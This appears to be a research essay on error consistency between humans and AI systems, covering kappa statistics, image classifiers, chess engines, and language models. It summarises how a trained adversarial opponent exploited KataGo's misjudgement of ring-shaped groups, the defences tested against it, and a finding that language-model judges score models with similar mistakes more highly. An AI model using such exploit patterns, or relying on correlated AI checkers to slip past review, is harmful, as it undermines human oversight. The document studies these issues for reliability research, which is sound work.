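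Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. When two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if the rest of its results were independent. In the example, the program behaves as if it had copied the player's success or failure on 37.5 per cent of the positions.

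Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. If the program solved 95 positions and the player 80, kappa could not exceed about 0.35, even if the player also missed all five positions the program missed. If the program solved everything, kappa would be 0 however many the player missed. A superhuman system can therefore look unlike people because it makes few mistakes.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right half the time, because kappa then equals the share of copied results whatever the system's accuracy. But accuracy still limits how high kappa can go. A system that got 95 per cent of such items right couldn't score above 0.1, because it would make too few of the errors that people make.

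Kappa is also noisy. To estimate the uncertainty, Klein and colleagues draw items at random from the test many times, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval. For the 100 chess positions, the interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.60. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 items and aiming for around 75 per cent accuracy.

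### People and image classifiers

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced this use of kappa in 2020 to compare people with networks that recognise objects in pictures. The networks' errors were very consistent with one another's, but little more consistent with people's than expected by chance. In 2021, the same group tested 52 networks on images with 17 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise. The best networks matched people's accuracy on most of these tests, but still tended to fail on different images from those people got wrong. Training on much larger collections of images had narrowed this difference.

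Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data and confirmed that people were more consistent with one another than with the networks. The ranking of networks was much less certain, because every network's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours'. Some comparisons also involved very different accuracies, which limited how high kappa could be. A newer set of distorted images, *LAION-C* (2025), gave kappa values between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks and people.

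In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the average consistency between two people. All four were closed commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 typically reached about 78 per cent of that level.

Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy does not explain the gap. Klein and colleagues' analysis gives some reason to doubt this, because a model that is more accurate than people can't reach as high a kappa as one that matches their accuracy. CLIP, one of the most humanlike open models, was about as accurate as people. However, several commercial models were as accurate as the four leaders but less consistent with people. Accuracy can't explain that difference, though chance might, since there were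 only 80 images.

The same study also came closer to testing whether models fail under the same changes as people. The models counted the colours in fields of dots. Earlier research suggests that people can keep track of roughly 6 to 12 colour groups, so if the models shared this limit, their accuracy should have begun to fall in that range. This did not happen in any family of models. A model's ranking also varied a good deal between tasks, so humanlike errors on silhouettes were a poor predictor of humanlike grouping of colours.

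### Altered images and humanlike representations

The kind of changes to pictures that mislead image classifiers can also mislead people who see the pictures only briefly. These changes can be barely noticeable, and the errors they cause once seemed unique to machines. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered images in ways that fooled several networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes than when the experimenters turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the image, so the pattern itself was misleading them, not just the loss of picture quality.

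In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They asked people, for example, which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, and people chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance. People and networks evidently share some sensitivity to these alterations, but the same alterations that can completely reverse a network's answer only shift people's choices slightly in the same direction.

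Other researchers have asked whether networks with more humanlike representations are also harder to mislead. They usually measure how humanlike a representation is by asking which of three pictures is the odd one out. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision models and found that those closest to human judgements performed better on unusual images. But when the models had to learn new categories from a few examples, both the most and the least humanlike did better than those in between.

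That comparison can't show that humanlike representations caused the robustness, since better training might have produced both. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) changed the representations themselves. They trained one model to imitate people's similarity judgements, used it to generate judgements about many more images, and adjusted existing networks to fit those judgements. The adjusted networks became better at learning from few examples and at handling images unlike those they were trained on.

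This is good evidence that human judgements contain information that networks can use, but both studies mainly measured whether the models failed less. They don't show whether the remaining failures were more like people's. A network could become much more robust and still make its remaining mistakes on pictures that people find easy.

### Hard positions in chess

Two systems may share errors simply because some items are hard for almost any system. Chess endgames let researchers measure part of this difficulty without relying on people or an engine. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, for which tablebases give the result with best play. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million decisions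 by online amateurs and 880,000 by strong tournament players.

Their simplest measure of difficulty is blunder potential, β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves throw away the result, β is 0.75. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The predicted blunder rate is then

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The formula fitted the amateurs' results best when c was about 15, and the tournament players' when c was about 100. When β is 0.75, it predicts that amateurs will blunder 17 per cent of the time and tournament players 3 per cent.

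Anderson and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell amateurs' blunders from their sound moves, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 75 per cent of the time using the difficulty of the position, 55 per cent using the two players' ratings, and 53 per cent using the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve its accuracy. Skill still matters when the position is held constant. In positions with enough recorded blunders to analyse separately, accuracy was 62 per cent using the player's rating alone.

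In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. These positions would be a good test of a model that imitates players at different levels, because making it generally weaker or stronger would not reproduce the pattern.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much error consistency can arise from difficulty alone. Suppose two players each have a c of 15 and choose their moves independently, on a test where half the positions have a β of 0.9 and half have a β of 0.3. Each player blunders on 37.5 per cent of the dangerous positions and 2.8 per cent of the safer ones, so both are right about 80 per cent of the time. Their observed agreement is 0.74 and kappa is about 0.19. That is half the value in the earlier example, even though the players' errors are related only because both find the same positions dangerous.

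### Predicting blunders without making them

Difficulty is harder to measure in positions with more pieces, but a network can learn to recognise where people blunder. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained such a network as a companion to Maia. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Tested on equal numbers of blunders and other moves, the network was right 67.7 per cent of the time when given only the board. Adding information such as ratings, remaining time and Stockfish's evaluation raised this to 71.7 per cent.

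For positions that had occurred more than ten times, a larger network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered. It was right 76.9 per cent of the time, probably because combining many players' choices reduces the noise. These positions came almost entirely from the start or end of games, so the result is weak evidence about the middle game.

Maia makes some of the same mistakes as humans. It matched fewer human moves as those moves got worse, but it nearly always matched more of them than Leela did, even when the moves were large mistakes. Still, when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the move-prediction models to predict blunders, the specialised networks did far better. Those networks never choose a move, so a system can predict human failures without sharing the process that leads to them.

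### The weakness in Go programs

In the board game Go, players surround territory with stones and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games, mainly because KataGo misjudged the safety of groups of stones that formed a ring.

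Apart from this strategy, the opponent played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. The programs therefore failed on positions that people could handle, under a kind of change that should not have mattered much.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had added positions with such rings to the program's training. For the second, the researchers trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a program around a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. They then trained new opponents against each defence. The table gives the opponents'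 results when the defended programs searched heavily, with 65,536 search steps per move.

| Defence | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|
| Added training positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. Programs trained against earlier opponents usually beat those opponents, and searching more made several of the new attacks less effective. But a slightly different ring, or different stones inside it, could bring the problem back. Tseng and colleagues judge that these differences hardly affect how hard the positions are for people. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular shapes, while a person who understands the danger can recognise it in many forms.

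KataGo's developer had suspected that the convolutional design caused the weakness, since a rule for judging small groups from local information might fail on large rings. A transformer can connect distant parts of the board directly, but the transformer program had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training by self-play is a more likely cause, because a program facing an opponent like itself may never encounter the positions that would correct its mistake. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

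Attacks of this kind were still a standard example of unreliability in a leading Go program at the end of 2025. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites them and also notes that another program often mishandles ladders, a pattern that beginners learn. The paper examines solvers that prove whether a group of stones can survive, whereas a network only estimates this.

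These failures are strong evidence that Go programs judge some groups differently from people, but weaker evidence that people have no comparable weaknesses. Wang and colleagues could train an opponent over a vast number of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Nobody can do that with a person, who will look out for a strange strategy after losing to it once. So part of the difference may be in when people and programs learn, rather than in how they judge a position. The studies of altered images also suggest that a search designed to mislead people would find some weaknesses.

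### Language models and everyday reasoning

Language models can make mistakes that look alien, such as illegal moves on unfamiliar boards, but they also share some mistakes with people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared the answers of 142 people and 46 language models to short questions about everyday events. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the task is to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It should get colder, but people and models often chose "warmer".

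People were right 71 per cent of the time on average. Gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google, matched them best, although it was right only 61 per cent of the time. Its accuracy across question categories and formats had a 0.89 correlation with people's. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90 and 87 per cent of the time but matched people less well because they avoided many common mistakes.

Lapses of attention don't fully explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan retested 70 other people on questions they had got wrong and some they had got right. The odds of a wrong answer were almost four times as high on the questions they had got wrong the first time. Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the story put coffee on the table, 79 per cent of people correctly said it would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent did when it was stew. Gemma-4-12b was also sensitive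 to such changes, but its correlation with people over these closely matched questions was only 0.40.

To find out what produced the match, Studdiford and Lupyan looked for two kinds of attention head in the model. One kind affected the answer most when an irrelevant detail changed, such as a painting becoming a mountain, and the other when a relevant relation changed, such as north becoming south. The heads sensitive to irrelevant details better predicted human accuracy on questions left out of the fitting. Switching them off also reduced the model's match with people more than switching off the heads sensitive to relations, or random heads.

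Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The experiment supports this more strongly for the model than for people, because the researchers could not change people's internal processing. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered the model's accuracy more, so some of the lost similarity may be due to general damage.

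Shared storytelling conventions could also explain some of the errors. A reader may assume that the stove matters because the story mentions it, and so infer that the stew is on it. Models trained on human writing would learn the same convention. People and models would then interpret the question the same way, but they might still reason about heat differently.

### Inference in both directions

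Errors can coincide without a common process when solvers share training data, when items are hard, or when the answer key contains mistakes. If a benchmark marks the sensible answer as wrong, everyone who gives that answer will appear to share an error. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical concern.

Identical wrong answers are stronger evidence of a similar process than failures on the same items, particularly when there are many ways to be wrong. If two players both blunder in a position with one sound move and 19 losing ones, that shows only that the position is hard. If they repeatedly choose the same losing move, they probably share something more specific, though it could still be a habit learned from the same games, as it is for Maia.

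A similar process can also fail differently if it runs under different limits. A version of CHREST with room for 30 patterns in short-term memory instead of three would recognise pieces in the same way but recall far more of the board, so its failures would no longer resemble a person's. People also fail differently when their limits change. Anderson et al. (2017), the longer version of the endgame study, found that with ten seconds left on the clock, amateurs' blunder rates ranged from about 5 to 7.5 per cent, depending on skill. When time had almost run out, the rates were close to 11 per cent at every skill level.

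This makes any result easy to explain after the fact. A researcher can credit the similar process if a supposedly humanlike system fails as people do, and blame different limits if it doesn't. To test the idea, the researcher has to state the limits in advance and predict how the errors will change when those limits change.

There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because error patterns are themselves one measure of whether a model's process is humanlike. If researchers call a model humanlike because it blunders in the same positions as club players, they can't then use those blunders as evidence that a humanlike process leads to humanlike failures.

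### Predicting errors from process

A study could avoid this by first measuring the process and then measuring errors on different positions. No such study appears to exist for chess, so what follows is a proposal.

Researchers would start with about 40 systems, including search-based engines, policy networks, models trained on human games, and language models. They would score each system on process measures that don't depend on which positions it gets wrong. The thinking-time and intervention tests from the proposed chess battery would qualify, as would recall of reflected positions. The researchers would combine the measures for this purpose only, using a rule chosen in advance, and publish the scores before the second stage.

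In that stage, the systems and a large group of players with similar ratings would face at least 1,000 new positions. The positions should be hard enough that the players find a sound move about 75 per cent of the time. Researchers would record separately whether the systems and players fail on the same positions and whether they choose the same wrong moves. They would also present altered versions of some positions to see whether the same changes help or harm both groups.

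Researchers should account for difficulty when they calculate kappa. They can calculate the expected agreement within groups of equally difficult positions and average the results, instead of deriving it from two overall accuracies. In the earlier test with dangerous and safer positions, this raises the expected agreement from 0.68 to 0.74, so an observed agreement of 0.80 would give a kappa of about 0.23 instead of 0.375. In endgames, blunder potential can serve as the measure of difficulty because it comes from the rules of chess, not from human results. For positions with more pieces, researchers would need a rougher measure from a simple search program.

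The main analysis could then estimate

κᵢ = a + bPᵢ + cAᵢ + dHᵢ,

where κᵢ is system i's error consistency with people, Pᵢ its process score and Aᵢ its accuracy. Hᵢ is 1 if the system learned from human games and 0 if it did not. If b is clearly above zero, systems with a more humanlike process share more errors with people than their accuracy and training data would lead one to expect. Because kappa depends on accuracy in a complicated way, researchers should also repeat the analysis using only systems about as accurate as the players.

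With forty systems, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.43, but only if the systems were unrelated. Nine versions of Maia would provide much less evidence than nine unrelated systems. A good check would be to leave out a whole family of related systems, fit the formula to the others, and use it to predict the missing family's errors.

The result would still be a correlation. To test for a cause, researchers could train pairs of networks that differ in one respect, such as whether they have a narrow memory bottleneck, and check whether the bottleneck makes errors more humanlike. If it did so even in networks never trained on human games, shared data could not be the explanation.

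### Failures that people can foresee or catch

Whether humanlike failures are desirable depends partly on who checks the system's work. In the example with 100 positions, the program was wrong on 20. A checker with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would have failed on four of those. The player in the example failed on ten, so the similarity more than doubled the number of mistakes that could go unnoticed. If the checker approves a move only when it matches their own choice, they will miss an error only when both chose the same wrong move, because different wrong moves would reveal a disagreement.

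AI systems that check other AI systems have the same problem. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models are with a variant of kappa that counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same answer. They found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. A second model may therefore catch far fewer mistakes than would be expected from its accuracy, even if a different company built it.

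The argument for humanlike failures depends on people being able to anticipate them, and evidence from chess suggests that people do this only moderately well. Anderson and colleagues showed 720 volunteers pairs of endgame positions and asked in which one the player had blundered. The volunteers were right 69 per cent of the time, and the classifier was right 79 per cent of the time. A statistical model of human error may therefore be more useful than intuition, even when the system being checked fails just as a person would.

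Failures unlike human ones are harder to anticipate. Superhuman Go programs had existed for years before researchers found their weakness with rings of stones. But a competent player watching such a game could see that the ring was in danger while the program still misjudged it. People can't catch errors this way when the work is too difficult for them to judge, or when nobody looks at it until it is too late to intervene.

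When a person reviews every answer, there is a good case for using a system whose mistakes differ from the reviewer's. When nobody can review the answers in time, predictable failures are more useful because the operator can avoid using the system where it is likely to fail. Another option is to add a checker that works differently from both the system and the person. In simple endgames, a tablebase can check moves perfectly, but few tasks outside chess have anything like it.
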